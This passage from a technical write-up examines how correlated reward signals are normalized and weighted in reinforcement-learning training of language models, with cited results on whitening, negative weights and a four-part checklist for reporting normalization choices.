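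On the first reading, correlation needs no correction. If a developer values accuracy and clarity separately, an answer that has both is better in two ways. On the other two readings, the developer regards the correlated signals as partly measuring the same thing. Olaleye and colleagues adopt the second reading and whiten the signals, which makes them uncorrelated, before adding them. Bai and colleagues also whiten their signals, but only among those that apply to the same task.

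Whitening can make the model worse at something the developer asked for. With two signals of weights $a>b$, Olaleye and colleagues prove that the second gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is a correlation of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores higher than one in the right format. This happened in an experiment on mathematics problems, where the average format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

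Their other results are mixed. In a tool-calling task with three or four signals, whitening led to higher training scores than GDPO in all ten pairs of runs, by nearly 4%. On new problems, its accuracy was slightly lower than GDPO's with three signals and 0.03 lower with four. The two methods also compute standard deviations over different groups, so the higher training scores may not be due to whitening.

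Giving credit for length only when an answer is correct made priorities work, but it also makes the signals correlated. In the tool-calling task, the format, length and structure signals dropped to zero whenever accuracy wasn't positive, so their correlation was largely built into the reward design.

### What a developer should write down

Developers who report that they normalized the rewards also need to record four choices, so that readers can tell how much influence each signal had.

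1. **Sample.** This includes the number of outputs per prompt, whether the program discards groups with identical scores, and what it does when a check doesn't apply. *AesCode* (2026), which trains models to write code for attractive web pages with seven signals, leaves out checks that are irrelevant to an output. Any artificial outputs also belong in the record, because planted options work here too: *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that adding failures to a group in which every output passes gives the passing outputs a positive score instead of zero.
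2. **Scope.** A program can compute the standard deviation over one prompt, over a batch or over a fixed reference set. In a search task, *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that scaling by prompt magnified negligible differences, while scaling by batch mostly measured how difficult each query was. Subtracting the prompt's mean without dividing worked best. Ichihara and colleagues fixed the scale in advance on older translation data, much like normalizing over a list of typical decisions, and did almost as well as with a new scale for every prompt. But the statistics differed between kinds of text, which can make training with a fixed scale unstable.
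3. **Statistic.** Besides the choice between standard deviation, ranks and no division, the record should give the small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. Olaleye and colleagues use 0.0001. A signal with a standard deviation of 0.0001 then gets only half the usual spread, so the constant also limits how far the program can stretch a very weak signal.
4. **Weights.** A weight of 0.5 before scaling has no effect if the program then divides that signal by its own standard deviation, because the division cancels it. The record should therefore say when the program applies the weights, whether they express importance or reliability, and whether they change during training, as they do in *SAW* (2026). The measured correlation of each signal with the final score belongs next to them, since it can differ greatly from the weight.
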